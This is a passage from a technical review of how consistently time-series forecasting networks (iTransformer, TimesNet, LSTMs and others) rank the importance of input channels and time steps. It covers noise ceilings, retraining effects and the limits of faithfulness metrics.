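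If we take the lower of the two resulting values each time, the lowest noise ceiling is 0.66, for iTransformer and TimeMixer on Electricity. The ceiling for TimesNet and TimeMixer is at least 0.83 on every dataset, but their median correlation was 0.103, so noise from the choice of donors and windows can't explain the lack of agreement. The networks also shared the same donors and windows, which strengthens this conclusion because errors common to two networks would tend to make their rankings more similar.

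### Rankings that change during the test period

High split-half reliability does not mean that a network's ranking will hold in another period, because the test windows overlap heavily. The ETTh1 test data cover 2,880 hours, and each window with its forecast spans 816 hours, so only three windows fit without overlapping. Two random halves of the 512 test windows therefore contain much of the same data.

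Choi and colleagues also divided the windows into four consecutive blocks and correlated the rankings from different blocks:

| Network | Electricity | Solar | ETTh1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| iTransformer | 0.007 | 0.658 | 0.533 |
| TimesNet | 0.033 | 0.945 | 0.333 |
| TimeMixer | 0.230 | 0.061 | 0.429 |

On Electricity, TimesNet's rankings from random halves had a correlation of 0.943, but its rankings from different blocks were practically unrelated. A block has half as many windows as a random half, but that alone would lower the correlation only to about 0.89. So TimesNet seems to rely on different customers' histories depending on the time of year or some other change in the data.

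This instability cannot explain why the three networks' rankings differ, since the researchers tested them on the same windows. But on Electricity, the rankings for both iTransformer and TimesNet changed from one block to the next, so a comparison of the two there applies only to the windows tested.

### Differences in accuracy and training

Networks with different errors may rank channels differently because one of them has learned the task better. iTransformer and TimeMixer had nearly equal errors on Electricity, but TimesNet's error exceeded iTransformer's by 19 percent there, 20 percent on Solar and 12 percent on ETTh1. DLinear, a linear model that forecasts each channel from its own history alone, had a slightly lower error than TimesNet on Electricity (0.1941 against 0.1954) and a lower error than TimeMixer on ETTh1 (0.5412 against 0.5658). In most of these comparisons, therefore, the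 models' errors differ too much for them to belong to the same Rashomon set with a narrow margin.

The networks also differ in how much they depend on other channels. Replacing all the other channels at once raised iTransformer's error by 32 percent on Electricity, 32 percent on Solar and 4 percent on ETTh1. For TimeMixer, the median increases were 148, 1,015 and 27 percent. TimeMixer's elevenfold error on Solar may partly reflect unnatural inputs, because the procedure does not match donors by time of day. The target's history can end at noon while every other channel ends at midnight, and a network that relies on the other channels for the time of day would then forecast for the wrong time. Choi and colleagues use TimeMixer's large increases only as evidence that it is sensitive to other channels.

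Each network was also trained only once, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the architecture from that of the random seed.

### Large joint effects and tiny single effects

On the Electricity dataset, iTransformer relies heavily on the other customers as a group but very little on any one of them. Replacing all 320 other customers' histories raised the error at the last forecast step by 53.3 percent, while replacing one candidate customer's history raised it by an average of 0.029 percent.

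Averaging over similar channels can produce such a gap. Suppose a forecast includes *w* times the average of *m* channels that all carry the same signal, with variance σ². Replacing one channel with an independent history changes the forecast by only 1/*m* of what replacing them all would. If the network's original errors are unrelated to the replacement, the expected increases in squared error are

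$$\frac{2w^2\sigma^2}{m^2} \quad\text{for one channel and}\quad 2w^2\sigma^2 \quad\text{for all } m .$$

If a network averages *m* interchangeable channels, the joint effect is *m*² times the single effect. On Electricity the ratio is about 1,800, which matches averaging 43 interchangeable customers. The real network is surely more complicated, but dozens of similar channels are enough to make the effect of replacing any one of them tiny.

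A second network might take the same signal from just one of the 43 channels. Replacing that channel would produce the full effect, and replacing any other would produce none. In the first network, all 43 would tie, and measurement noise would determine their order. The two rankings would be unrelated even though both networks use the same information and, if the copies are exact, make the same forecasts. Replacing the whole group would raise the error equally in both.

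A rank correlation uses only the order of the effects, so a difference between 0.03 and 0.02 percent counts as much as one between 30 and 2 percent. This makes rankings fragile when effects are near zero. In the early measurements on Electricity, the single-channel effect had a standard deviation of 0.325 across random seeds, eleven times its average. For the three-network comparison, Choi and colleagues reduced this problem by measuring error over the whole forecast instead of at its last step and by using 16 donor assignments instead of 5. Of the nine reliability values, iTransformer's on Electricity was still the lowest.

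Replacing a few channels together did not isolate the influential ones. On Electricity, replacing the ten channels most useful to the ridge predictor raised iTransformer's error over the whole forecast by 1.0 percent, compared with 0.7 percent for ten random channels and 32.1 percent for all channels.

On Solar, replacing one channel at a time overstates each channel's importance instead. Each replacement raised the error at the last step by 8.8 percent on average, so three such increases add up to more than the 19.4 percent increase from replacing all 136 other channels. Histories that all come from one donor are consistent with each other, but a single replaced channel is inconsistent with the rest, and this inconsistency may add to the error caused by the lost information. Replacing the target's own history raised the error by 12.4 percent on Solar, less than replacing all the other channels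 together, and by 432 percent on Electricity.

Two networks can therefore appear to agree or disagree depending on whether the comparison includes the target's own history. On Electricity, that history would probably rank first in any accurate network, which would produce perfect top-1 agreement. Choi and colleagues leave it out and rank only the other channels, where agreement is harder to reach.

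### Reliance at different points of the forecast

The ranking also varies within a single network according to which part of the forecast the analyst examines. For each of five datasets, Choi and colleagues took one iTransformer that forecasts 720 steps and measured its reliance at steps 96, 192, 336 and 720 separately. The median correlations over 36 targets were:

| Forecast steps compared | Median rank correlation |
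|---|---|
| 96 and 192 | 0.482 |
| 96 and 336 | 0.148 |
| 96 and 720 | 0.392 |
| 192 and 336 | 0.366 |
| 192 and 720 | 0.163 |
| 336 and 720 | 0.364 |

These values are low, but noise may account for much of that. Reliance at a single step is harder to measure than reliance over the whole forecast. At the last step on Solar, the split-half reliability was 0.348 for donors and 0.058 for windows. If the other steps are equally noisy, we would expect even identical true rankings to correlate at no more than 0.35 on Solar. On ETTh1 both reliabilities were 0.943, so noise would explain little. Because the medians combine all five datasets, they don't show how much of the change is real.

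Results were similar for separately trained iTransformers. On ETTh1, the networks for 336 and 720 steps had a median correlation of 0.771 in their reliance at the last step. The median correlation was −0.135 between the Electricity networks for 192 and 336 steps, and −0.192 between the Solar networks for 336 and 720 steps. So two networks of one architecture can agree as little as two of different architectures, although the forecast lengths differed in these comparisons and the measurements were noisy.

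### Related experiments

No other study seems to have compared full channel rankings from the same replacement procedure across several neural forecasters. The nearest support comes from another team's paper, *When Time Series Foundation Models Fail Under Cross-Channel Dependence* (Choi, Jang and colleagues, 2026), which tested five forecasters pretrained on large collections of series. On synthetic data where the target was an exact delayed copy of another channel, a sparse linear regression fitted to the same history predicted the target almost perfectly. Chronos-2 did much better with the second channel's history than without it, but the other four models improved little. Adding duplicate channels, which carry no new information, raised Chronos-2's average error and lowered CITRAS-FM's. How much a channel affects a model's forecasts can therefore differ from how useful the channel is,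 even when its usefulness is known exactly. However, the five models differ in training data as well as architecture, and the study does not rank channels.

*Temporal Predictive Multiplicity* (Albini, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) compared forecasts instead of attributions, using 19 neural architectures and 11 datasets. For one week of Bitcoin prices, of 173 models with nearly equal accuracy, 75 predicted a rise and 98 predicted a fall. These models cannot all compute the same function, which makes it more plausible that they rank channels differently but does not establish that they do.

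The choice of datasets may also matter. *Channel Dependence, Limited Lookback Windows, and the Simplicity of Datasets* (2025) argues that standard benchmarks lack realistic interactions between channels and that models don't need other channels to reach top accuracy on them. If so, training does little to make a network rely on one outside channel more than another. However, Kreuzer, Zdravkovic and Papapetrou (2025), in *PAX-TS*, found that in an iTransformer trained on ETTh1, small changes to one channel moved the forecasts of two others more than changes to those channels' own histories did. That network forecast only 20 steps from the previous 20, and the researchers measured changes in the forecast rather than in its error.

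Ali and colleagues found much closer agreement when they replaced whole channel histories in a random forest and a Transformer that predict solar proton events. The same four of 13 inputs scored highest in both models, with the two lowest-energy electron bands first and second in each and only the third and fourth places reversed. Two random rankings would share a top four about once in 715 cases. When they separated the results by warning time and repeated the test with X-ray data added, the lowest-energy band ranked first in ten of twelve cases.

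Several differences from the three-network experiment could explain this agreement. Each score was the median over 63 trained models of one type, which removes much of the variation between individual models. The low-energy bands also show the start of an electron rise more clearly against the background. Finally, the agreement is limited to the top four inputs. The other nine scored 0.003 or less in both models, so a rank correlation over all 13 would depend largely on the order of inputs that barely affect either model.

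## Comparisons of time-step rankings on real data

Choi and colleagues found almost no agreement between three networks on which channels matter. The time steps that matter may also differ between networks, but much less research has addressed this. The most detailed comparison comes from Zhao and colleagues, who used *TempShap* to score every cell of the input window for an LSTM, a small Transformer and DLinear.

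### A score for every reading

*TempShap* treats each cell as a separate player. A cell's baseline value is its channel's training average, and the payoff is the negative squared error at one forecast step. A reading gets a positive score if it made the forecast more accurate and a negative score if it made the forecast less accurate. Because the payoff includes the true outcome, analysts can compute the scores only once that outcome is known.

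For a window of the Jena weather data, *TempShap* sets all 336 cells to baseline and restores them one at a time in random order, then repeats this in the reverse order, which takes 674 runs of the forecaster. Any two cells are restored in opposite orders in the two passes, so the interaction between them contributes the same amount whatever order was drawn. Only interactions among three or more cells cause sampling noise. DLinear has no such interactions, so one pair of passes gives its exact scores. The results on real data use 32 pairs of passes.

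To summarise when information matters, Zhao and colleagues take *g*(*t*), the average absolute score at time step *t*, and compute its centre:

$$\bar t = \frac{\sum_t t\,g(t)}{\sum_t g(t)} .$$

Step 0 is the oldest of the window's 24 steps and step 23 is the newest, so a higher centre means more weight on recent readings. In a test on synthetic data, the target depended on one channel at steps 8 to 11 and on another at steps 16 to 19. The true centres were 9.5 and 17.5, and *TempShap* estimated 9.7 and 17.0.

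### Lag profiles of three forecasters

Each real forecaster predicted one channel for the next 24 steps: temperature on Jena, oil temperature on ETTh1, and one currency's rate on Exchange-Rate, which has daily data for eight currencies. These were the centres:

| Dataset | LSTM | Transformer | DLinear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jena | 12.5 | 11.9 | 11.4 |
| ETTh1 | 12.6 | 13.0 | 12.2 |
| Exchange-Rate | 14.3 | 11.5 | 11.5 |

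The centre would be 11.5 if every time step had the same average score, and seven of the nine values are within 1.1 steps of that. Zhao and colleagues conclude that there is no consistent recency ordering across architectures, since the LSTM has the latest centre on two datasets and the Transformer has the latest on the third. The LSTM's centre is later than DLinear's on all three datasets. This would fit a recurrent network's tendency to lose information from earlier steps, but it would also happen by chance one time in eight if either order were equally likely on each dataset.

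That pattern also depends on the baseline. In a control experiment, Zhao and colleagues predicted each absent reading from the remaining readings of the same channel instead of using the training average. The LSTM's centre on Exchange-Rate moved three steps towards the past. Adding the reported shifts to the centres above gives approximately:

| Dataset | LSTM | Transformer | DLinear |
|---|---|---|---|
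| Jena | 11.9 | 11.2 | 11.4 |
| ETTh1 | 11.6 | 12.6 | 12.4 |
| Exchange-Rate | 11.3 | 11.8 | 12.2 |

On Exchange-Rate, the LSTM now has the earliest centre and DLinear the latest. Neither baseline is wrong, but the second also credits a reading for the information it carries about its neighbours, which spreads scores along an autocorrelated series. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) describes a related problem in which some methods, under autocorrelation, cannot separate an old reading's direct effect from its indirect effect through a later reading.

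Differences in accuracy also complicate the comparison. DLinear's error, relative to a naive forecast, was less than half of the other two models' on every dataset and less than a tenth on Exchange-Rate. Only the LSTM and the Transformer were about equally accurate. Their centres differ by 0.6 steps on Jena and by 0.4 in the opposite direction on ETTh1. They differ by 2.8 steps on Exchange-Rate, but the Transformer's scores there are the noisiest of the nine cases. With 32 pairs of passes, its centre was still off by about 0.6 steps on average, compared with at most 0.04 in the other eight cases. Each centre also comes from a single training run, so the differences in the table may reflect chance in training as well as architecture.

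The lack of a consistent order does not show that the networks rank time steps differently. Even if all three relied on the same steps, small differences from training would put different networks ahead on different datasets. Similar centres do not show agreement either, because a network that uses only steps 11 and 12 and one that uses only the oldest and newest steps can both have a centre of 11.5. Zhao and colleagues plot the full profiles and describe most as nearly uniform, with departures that depend on the dataset and the model. When a profile is nearly flat, tiny differences determine the ranking of its time steps. The paper does not report rank correlations between the models' profiles.

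An average of absolute scores also does not show whether higher values at a time step go with a higher or lower prediction. Kreuzer and colleagues explain one property of a forecast at a time, such as its maximum. In one of their examples, higher values at any of the first 19 steps went with a higher predicted maximum, but a higher value at the last step went with a lower one. Another model could give the last step the same absolute score with the opposite sign.

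*TempShap* found more agreement about channels. The target's own history ranked first for all three models on ETTh1 and Exchange-Rate. On Jena, potential temperature ranked first for the LSTM and the Transformer, and air density ranked first for DLinear. The two are physically related, so a model can partly substitute one for the other. The Jena rankings also depend on how much of the forecast they cover. DLinear's channel ranking over the first two hours nearly matched its ranking over all 24 (Kendall's tau of at least 0.9). The LSTM took 16 hours to reach the same level of agreement, and the Transformer took 17. DLinear's agreement with either network could therefore be different for a 6-hour forecast than for a 24-hour one.

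### One method's scores on five networks

*WinTSR* (Islam and Fox, 2025) covered more architectures: DLinear, the recurrent SegRNN, the convolutional MICN, iTransformer, and CALF, which adapts a pretrained language model to time series. Like the temporal saliency rescaling of the 2020 benchmark, its method multiplies a time score by a feature score. But it replaces inputs with random values and bases both scores on changes in the network's output rather than in its attributions.

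A cell with a feature score of 2 at a step with a time score of 0.2 gets a combined score of 0.4, so it ranks below a cell with a feature score of 1 at a step with a time score of 0.9. For 96 steps and five channels, the method needs 576 altered inputs. It was 32 to 367 times faster than the original rescaling, which recomputes Integrated Gradients after each replacement.

Islam and Fox tested the method on electricity use, road traffic and deaths in intensive care. They measured how much the output changed when they masked the highest-ranked 5 to 15 percent of cells (comprehensiveness, where a larger change is better) and when they masked all the other cells (sufficiency, where a smaller change is better).

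| Network | Forecast error (mean squared) | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| DLinear | 0.25 | 11.8 | 11.3 |
| MICN | 0.29 | 12.7 | 9.8 |
| SegRNN | 0.14 | 12.7 | 12.1 |
| iTransformer | 0.11 | 12.7 | 14.5 |
| CALF | 0.15 | 13.0 | 14.3 |

On these electricity data, three networks have the same comprehensiveness even though MICN's error is more than twice iTransformer's. These scores measure only how well the method identified inputs that affect each network, so MICN and SegRNN could both score 12.7 even if MICN's top cells were all in the last few hours and SegRNN's were a day earlier. Islam and Fox had to rank the cells of all five networks to compute the scores, but they did not correlate the rankings. They plot relevance only for iTransformer, where the latest hour and the same hour on the previous day stand out for electricity and traffic.

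Even for that one network, the attribution method affects which times seem important. In an example from the intensive-care data, the original rescaling and another method, WinIT, placed the most important readings in the last 12 of 48 hours. WinTSR and ablation also found important readings in the first 12 hours.

Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of post-hoc interpretability methods in time-series classification*, had already scored six methods on convolutional, bidirectional LSTM and Transformer classifiers. They randomly corrupted inputs during training so that the corrupted inputs in the later test would resemble the training data, which makes a drop in confidence easier to interpret. However, their measures also assess how well a method ranks time steps for one network, not whether its rankings agree across networks.

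These scores also depend on how the test removes inputs. Zhao and colleagues deleted cells in order of their signed *TempShap* scores and compared the loss of accuracy with the loss under other rankings. *TempShap* beat single-cell ablation in 26 of 27 runs when they replaced deleted cells with training averages, but in only 11 when they predicted the deleted cells from the remaining ones.

### Opposite rankings that are equally faithful

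*TimeSAE* (Oublal, Bouniot et al., 2026) defines a faithful explanation as one that reflects a given model's reasoning, so that someone could predict the model's output from it. It also uses a stricter condition, order-faithfulness, which requires that if one change has a larger causal effect on the model's output than another, the explanation preserves that order. Both definitions refer to a single model. If the same changes have effects in opposite orders on two models, order-faithful explanations of those models must also give opposite orders.

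Suppose two forecasters predict electricity use from three past readings:

| Forecaster | Weight on the last hour | Weight on the same hour yesterday | Weight on the same hour last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

If all three readings are 10, both forecasts are 10. Ablation with a baseline of zero gives scores of 6, 3 and 1 for A and 1, 3 and 6 for B, so the rank correlation between them is −1. Deleting inputs from each forecaster in the order of its own ranking, highest first, lowers both forecasts from 10 to 4, then 1, then 0. Keeping only the top-ranked input leaves both forecasts at 6. The two rankings therefore have the same comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores.

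Each ranking is faithful only to its own forecaster. If we delete B's inputs in A's order, the forecast falls from 10 to 9, then 6, then 0, the slowest possible decline.

Identical rankings can also receive different faithfulness scores. A third forecaster with weights of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25 ranks the readings in the same order as A, but deleting its top input lowers the forecast by 4 instead of 6. Its ranking is just as correct, and the drop is smaller because importance is spread more evenly. Faithfulness scores therefore cannot show whether rankings agree.

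A and B make the same forecast in this example, but real models with nearly equal accuracy often make different ones. Albini and colleagues found near-optimal models whose forecast trajectories had a correlation of about −0.7. If one forecast rises where the other falls, attributions of the forecast value explain two different predictions. An error-based payoff at least compares both models with the same outcome.

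### Agreement between windows of one network

The 2023 study *On the Consistency and Robustness of Saliency Explanations for Time Series Classification* reports many Kendall correlations for an LSTM, a TCN and a Transformer. These correlations compare different placements of the same data within one network, though readers could easily mistake them for correlations between the three networks.

The researchers took single-channel series from five real datasets and put each one into a larger frame, four columns wide and two-thirds longer than the series. Random noise filled the rest. They placed the same series near the top, in the middle or near the bottom of the frame, trained the classifiers on all three versions, and ranked the cells. They then measured whether the real readings kept their order when the series moved. They also computed recall, the share of the real readings that appeared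 among the top-ranked cells. These are the results for ablation on the Power Demand data:

| Network | Average Kendall's tau between placements | Recall (top, middle, bottom) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.87 | 0.07, 0.00, 0.00 |
| TCN | 0.25 | 0.45, 0.32, 0.32 |
| Transformer | −0.05 | 0.83, 0.93, 0.93 |

The real readings fill 15 percent of the frame, so a random ranking of the same length would have a recall of about 0.15. The LSTM's ranking was the most consistent, but its top cells were almost all noise. The Transformer's top cells were mostly real readings, though their order changed with the placement. This difference between the models was just as strong on the Wine data but weaker on the other three datasets.

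In a second experiment, the researchers swapped the real column with a noise column and retrained the network. With Integrated Gradients on heartbeat recordings, the rankings of the real readings before and after the swap had an average tau of 0.97 for the LSTM, 0.21 for the TCN and 0.42 for the Transformer. These figures don't measure whether the LSTM and the Transformer rank the readings alike, because two networks could each have a tau of 0.97 with their own retrained versions and still rank the readings in opposite orders.

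### Pretrained forecasters

Pretrained forecasters can forecast new series with little or no further training. Widener, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2025), in *On Identifying Why and When Foundation Models Perform Well on Time-Series Forecasting*, compared one of them, Chronos, with the language model Llama, the statistical model ARIMA and gradient-boosted trees. For six share-price series, they divided each history into 20 equal segments and used a variant of LIME to estimate how much each segment affected the last forecast value.

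ARIMA appeared to depend mainly on the latest segment, and for two of the six shares no earlier segment had any noticeable effect. For Chronos, importance was spread more evenly, with slightly more on later segments. But the researchers replaced ARIMA's segments with their local average and Chronos's with zeros. A local average changes a share price only a little, whereas zeros make the price appear to collapse mid-series. This more extreme replacement may be why earlier segments seem to matter more in Chronos.

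Widener and colleagues applied SHAP directly to the boosted trees, but for Chronos they trained a second set of boosted trees to imitate its forecasts and explained those instead. In both cases, four of the five top-ranked features were lagged values. This might mean that Chronos and the original trees use similar information, or only that two tree models with lagged inputs tend to rank features similarly. They checked how closely the imitation matched Chronos's forecasts, but forecasters A and B show that models with matching forecasts can still have different rankings.

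Researchers could now avoid both problems. *Unified Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasting* (2026) describes Darts, a software library that applies the same permutation-based SHAP algorithm to pretrained and ordinary neural forecasters without a stand-in model. Researchers would still need to use the same history length, background data and output for every model.

### Rank correlations outside time-step studies

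Some recent studies compare rankings across model families, but they rank channels or features instead of time steps. In *A Responsible Artificial Intelligence Framework for Groundwater Modeling* (2026), SHAP ranked pumping volume and recharge depth as the main external drivers for both an LSTM and a Transformer, ahead of rain and temperature. The study describes this agreement but gives no correlation. In *ML-IAM v1.0*, the LSTM and the Transformer-based model both ranked the carbon price as the top driver of carbon dioxide, and both had GDP, population and the cost of solar panels in their top eight. The LSTM also gave high ranks to markers for missing data, which mainly identify the simulation a series came from.

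*Shapley Value-Guided Adaptive Ensemble Learning for Explainable Financial Fraud Detection* (Uddin and Aziz, 2026) reports a Spearman correlation of −0.145 between the feature rankings of an LSTM and XGBoost, with a 95 percent interval from −0.411 to 0.126. But Uddin and Aziz used a different SHAP algorithm for each model. When they applied two SHAP algorithms to the same LSTM, the rankings had a correlation of only 0.489. Much of the apparent disagreement between the models could therefore come from the difference in SHAP algorithms.

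*A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) averaged SHAP rankings over repeated training runs before comparing six models on 47 features. Correlations between the models' full rankings ranged from 0.83 to 0.98, but they were high because most features had little importance in every model. The models' top five features overlapped much less than these correlations suggest. The Jaccard index for the top five averaged 0.44 and ranged from 0.11 to 1.00 for individual pairs of models, compared with about 0.06 for random lists.

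The same can happen with time steps. Suppose two forecasting models take 96 hourly readings as input, and the influence of older readings fades steadily in both, so they rank the oldest 80 identically. If they rank the latest 16 in reverse order of each other, Spearman's rho is still 0.99, although their top-five lists have no hour in common.

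## Retraining one architecture with new seeds and optimizers

Choi and colleagues trained each network only once, so the near-zero correlations between the networks' channel rankings could come from randomness in training rather than differences between the architectures. Two iTransformers trained with different seeds might agree just as little.

Spearman's rho allows an exact split between these two explanations. Let ρ<sub>AA</sub> be the average correlation between two training runs of architecture A, ρ<sub>BB</sub> the same for B, and ρ<sub>AB</sub> the average correlation between a run of A and a run of B. Then

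$$1-\rho_{AB} = \underbrace{1-\frac{\rho_{AA}+\rho_{BB}}{2}}_{\text{retraining}} + \underbrace{\frac{\rho_{AA}+\rho_{BB}}{2}-\rho_{AB}}_{\text{architecture}} .$$

The second part is proportional to the squared distance between the two architectures' average ranks, because 1 − ρ is a scaled sum of squared rank differences. If ρ<sub>AB</sub> is zero, architecture accounts for 80 percent of the disagreement when reruns of each architecture have a correlation of 0.8, but only 20 percent when that correlation is 0.2.

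The most detailed study of reruns for time-series networks comes from Cortesi and colleagues, although they measured mainly forecasts and not rankings.

### Twelve configurations with similar errors

Cortesi and colleagues predicted the next day's volatility (how much a share's price fluctuates) for companies in the S&P 500 index between 2000 and 2024. Each network received the previous 100 daily values. The four architectures were a multilayer perceptron (MLP, a plain feedforward network), a convolutional network (CNN), an LSTM and a Transformer.

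They trained each architecture with three optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a network's weights. SGD follows the plain gradient on small batches of data, Adam adapts the step size for each weight, and Muon adjusts whole weight matrices at once. For each of the 12 configurations, they tuned the learning rate and the weight decay (a penalty on large weights). They then trained 13 networks per configuration, each with new seeds for the starting weights and the order of the training data, and tested them on 564,795 observations.

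The average errors ranged from 0.5747 for the CNN with Adam to 0.5905 for the CNN with SGD, on a scale where 1 is the error of always predicting the mean. Ordinary linear regression had an error of 0.5751. A linear model that uses weekly, monthly and quarterly averages had the lowest error, at 0.5671.

Of the 66 pairs of configurations, 59 had no statistically significant difference in error, but their errors were not necessarily equal. The SGD runs varied so much that even the gap between 0.5747 and 0.5905 was not significant. A separate equivalence test supported a difference of less than 0.005, or about 0.9 percent of the error, for 31 of the 66 pairs, and a difference of less than 0.001 for none.

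### Distances between forecasts

To compare two networks *f* and *g*, Cortesi and colleagues computed the root-mean-square difference *D*(*f*, *g*) between their forecasts over the whole test set. For configurations A and B, *W<sub>A</sub>* and *W<sub>B</sub>* are the average distances between two runs of the same configuration, and *C<sub>AB</sub>* is the average distance between a run of A and a run of B. Their main measure is the ratio

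$$R_{AB} = \frac{C_{AB}}{(W_A+W_B)/2} .$$

A ratio of 2 means that changing the configuration moves the forecasts twice as far as retraining does. The results for Adam and Muon were:

| Architecture | Two Adam runs | Two Muon runs | One run of each | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 0.0400 | 0.0119 | 0.0539 | 2.08 (1.81 to 2.39) |
| CNN | 0.0475 | 0.0364 | 0.0580 | 1.38 (1.29 to 1.48) |
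| LSTM | 0.0477 | 0.0519 | 0.0693 | 1.39 (1.24 to 1.56) |
| Transformer | 0.0461 | 0.0505 | 0.0545 | 1.13 (1.04 to 1.22) |

The MLP's ratio is high partly because its Muon runs were very similar to each other, which lowers the average in the denominator. Dividing instead by the larger of the two within-configuration distances gives 1.35 for the MLP and 1.08 for the Transformer. The Transformer's interval then runs from 0.89 to 1.31, so its Adam and Muon runs may be no further apart than two Muon runs.

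Squared distances between forecasts, like rank disagreement, can be split into a part due to the optimizer and a part due to retraining. The optimizer accounts for about 70 percent of the squared distance between Adam and Muon runs of the MLP, just under half for the CNN and the LSTM, and 21 percent for the Transformer. These shares are approximate because the published distances were averaged before squaring.

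Retraining can also matter more than changing the optimizer. Two LSTMs trained with SGD differed by 0.107 on average, while an Adam-trained and a Muon-trained LSTM differed by 0.069. With one run per configuration, a researcher could not tell whether a difference came from retraining or from the optimizer.

### Identical starting weights

In a second experiment, Cortesi and colleagues trained every configuration from three sets of starting weights, using the same three sets for all optimizers within an architecture. All 36 runs used the same order of training data. In 11 of 12 comparisons, changing only the optimizer left networks 1.3 to 7.8 times further apart than changing only the starting weights. The two distances were almost equal in the remaining comparison, between Adam and Muon on the Transformer.

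The paired networks' forecasts differed by 5 to 17 percent of the typical forecast error, while the sizes of their errors differed by less than 0.7 percent of that typical error.

The largest ratio, 7.8, is for the MLP with Adam and Muon. The distance between those two optimizers was almost the same in both experiments, at 0.0539 in the first and 0.0548 in the second. The ratio rose because reruns became much more alike. Their distance fell from 0.0400 for Adam in the first experiment to at most 0.0070 for either optimizer in the second. Every run in the second experiment saw the data in the same order, so data order plausibly causes more of the usual variation between reruns than starting weights do. Differences in training length between the two experiments could also have contributed. The 13-run figures are more relevant for judging whether a change matters more than ordinary retraining,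 because ordinary retraining changes the data order too.

The experiment also does not completely isolate the effect of the optimizer, because each optimizer kept its own tuned settings. For the MLP, weight decay was 0.91 with Muon and 0.01 with Adam, which may explain some of the difference between their forecasts.

Training length can matter about as much as the seed. When the researchers trained an MLP with SGD for 20 more passes through the data without changing any settings, its forecasts moved by 0.043, slightly more than the distance between two Adam-trained MLPs. When they continued training at a tenth of the learning rate, the training error fell further and the loss surface around the solution became more sharply curved. They conclude that the original learning rate had kept the network from settling into a minimum. Two otherwise identically trained networks may therefore compute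 different functions if they stop at different points.

### Lag profiles within an architecture

Cortesi and colleagues also used SHAP to score the 100 lags. They averaged the absolute scores over test observations, normalised them within each run, and took the median over the 13 runs at each lag. In the CNNs, recent lags dominated under every optimizer, but the scores of the less important lags differed between optimizers. In the LSTMs, Adam concentrated importance on recent lags, while Muon added a pronounced band of important lags in the middle of the window.

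Because of this difference, someone comparing a CNN with a Muon-trained LSTM might wrongly attribute the middle band to the LSTM's recurrent memory. An Adam-trained LSTM has the same memory but puts more of its weight on recent lags.

The profiles do not show how closely the rankings agree, and the study does not report rank correlations between runs, optimizers or architectures. Its appendix on attribution includes one top-ten comparison, using three trained Transformers, one per optimizer. For each model, the same ten lags stayed on top when the SHAP scores were recomputed with new random samples or twice as many samples. This tests only the noise in the SHAP estimates, so two separately trained Transformers could still have different top tens.

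The SHAP algorithm also differed between architectures. The researchers used DeepSHAP, which traces contributions back through the network's layers, for the MLP and the CNN. For the LSTM and the Transformer they used KernelSHAP, which needs only the network's outputs for altered inputs. They had tried DeepSHAP on the Transformer, but its scores failed a check of whether they added up to the forecast. The profiles are therefore much better for comparing optimizers within an architecture than for comparing architectures such as a CNN and an LSTM.

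Other work confirms that retraining alone can change attributions. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) trained five bidirectional LSTMs that differed only in their seed, and their importance scores for the same features varied widely. Changing the seed of the explanation method had a much smaller effect. In an extreme case with only 13 coral samples, *What makes vertical federated learning work with thirteen samples?* (2026) found that a network's random starting weights largely determined its gradient ranking.

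A comparison with reruns is only useful if the reruns can vary. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared the attributions of tree ensembles and linear models on the same data split, and found that agreement was 0.636 lower across the two classes than within a class. Its within-class comparison used XGBoost models with different seeds, which showed no variation. Caraker and colleagues got the same result from XGBoost after switching off random sampling of rows and columns. Neural networks start from random weights, so their reruns would rarely be identical, and the gap between cross-architecture and within-architecture agreement could be much smaller.

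### Forecast direction and timing across 19 architectures

Albini and colleagues compared only forecasts. They trained their 19 architectures on 11 datasets with ten seeds and several learning rates, batch sizes and input lengths. For each target, they kept the Rashomon set, defined as every model whose validation error was within 5 percent of the best.

At 80 percent of forecast steps, averaged over the datasets, at least one of these models predicted that the series would rise and another that it would fall. The earliest and latest predicted peaks were, on average, 57 percent of the forecast period apart. For one day of electricity demand in Queensland, 165 models predicted a peak in the evening and 167 predicted it the next morning.

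Some of these figures depend on extreme models. A set with more models is more likely to contain one that disagrees with the rest, and the sets ranged from a single model to 1,435. For datasets with several targets, the averages also use the target with the most disagreement. The share of models that go against the majority at a given step is a more typical measure, and it averaged 20 percent. Even this share counts tiny movements, so a forecast of almost no change can fall on either side.

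Albini and colleagues used Adam for every model, so differences in optimizer cannot explain the disagreement. But their measures pool all the near-optimal models for a target, so two models that disagree may differ in architecture, seed, learning rate, or several of these. They leave attributions to future work.

### From different forecasts to different attributions

*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) suggests that conflicting predictions may lead to contradictory explanations. For Shapley values, the connection follows from the fact that the values add up to the forecast minus the baseline forecast. For models A and B with the same input *x* and baseline *b*,

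$$\sum_c\big(\phi_c^A-\phi_c^B\big) = \big[A(x)-B(x)\big]-\big[A(b)-B(b)\big] .$$

If the right-hand side is not zero, at least one input must have different attributions in the two models. The same holds for Integrated Gradients, whose scores have the same sum.

Different forecasts do not guarantee different attributions, because the baseline forecasts may differ by the same amount. For example, if model B always predicts 2 units more than model A, their attributions are identical. When SHAP fills in absent inputs from background data, the average forecast over that data serves as the baseline forecast.

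If the sums of two models' attributions over *n* inputs differ by Δ, the attributions for at least one input must differ by |Δ|/*n* or more, but this bound can be tiny. The forecasts of Adam-trained and Muon-trained MLPs typically differed by 0.054. With 100 lags and equal baseline forecasts, this guarantees only that the attributions for some lag differ by at least 0.00054.

Nor does a different sum imply a different ranking. Suppose two models predict tomorrow's change in a price from three inputs, and both predict no change at the baseline:

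| Model | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Predicted change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | −2 | −1 | 1 |
| B | 4 | −3 | −2 | −1 |

Model A predicts a rise and model B predicts a fall, even though the inputs' attributions have the same signs and the same order by absolute size in both models. The forecasts differ in direction because inputs 2 and 3 lower them by slightly different amounts.

If the Shapley values use squared error as the payoff, their sum depends on each model's accuracy rather than its predictions. For example, a forecast that is 1 unit too high has the same squared error as one that is 1 unit too low. If their baseline errors are also equal, the two sets of attributions have the same sum.

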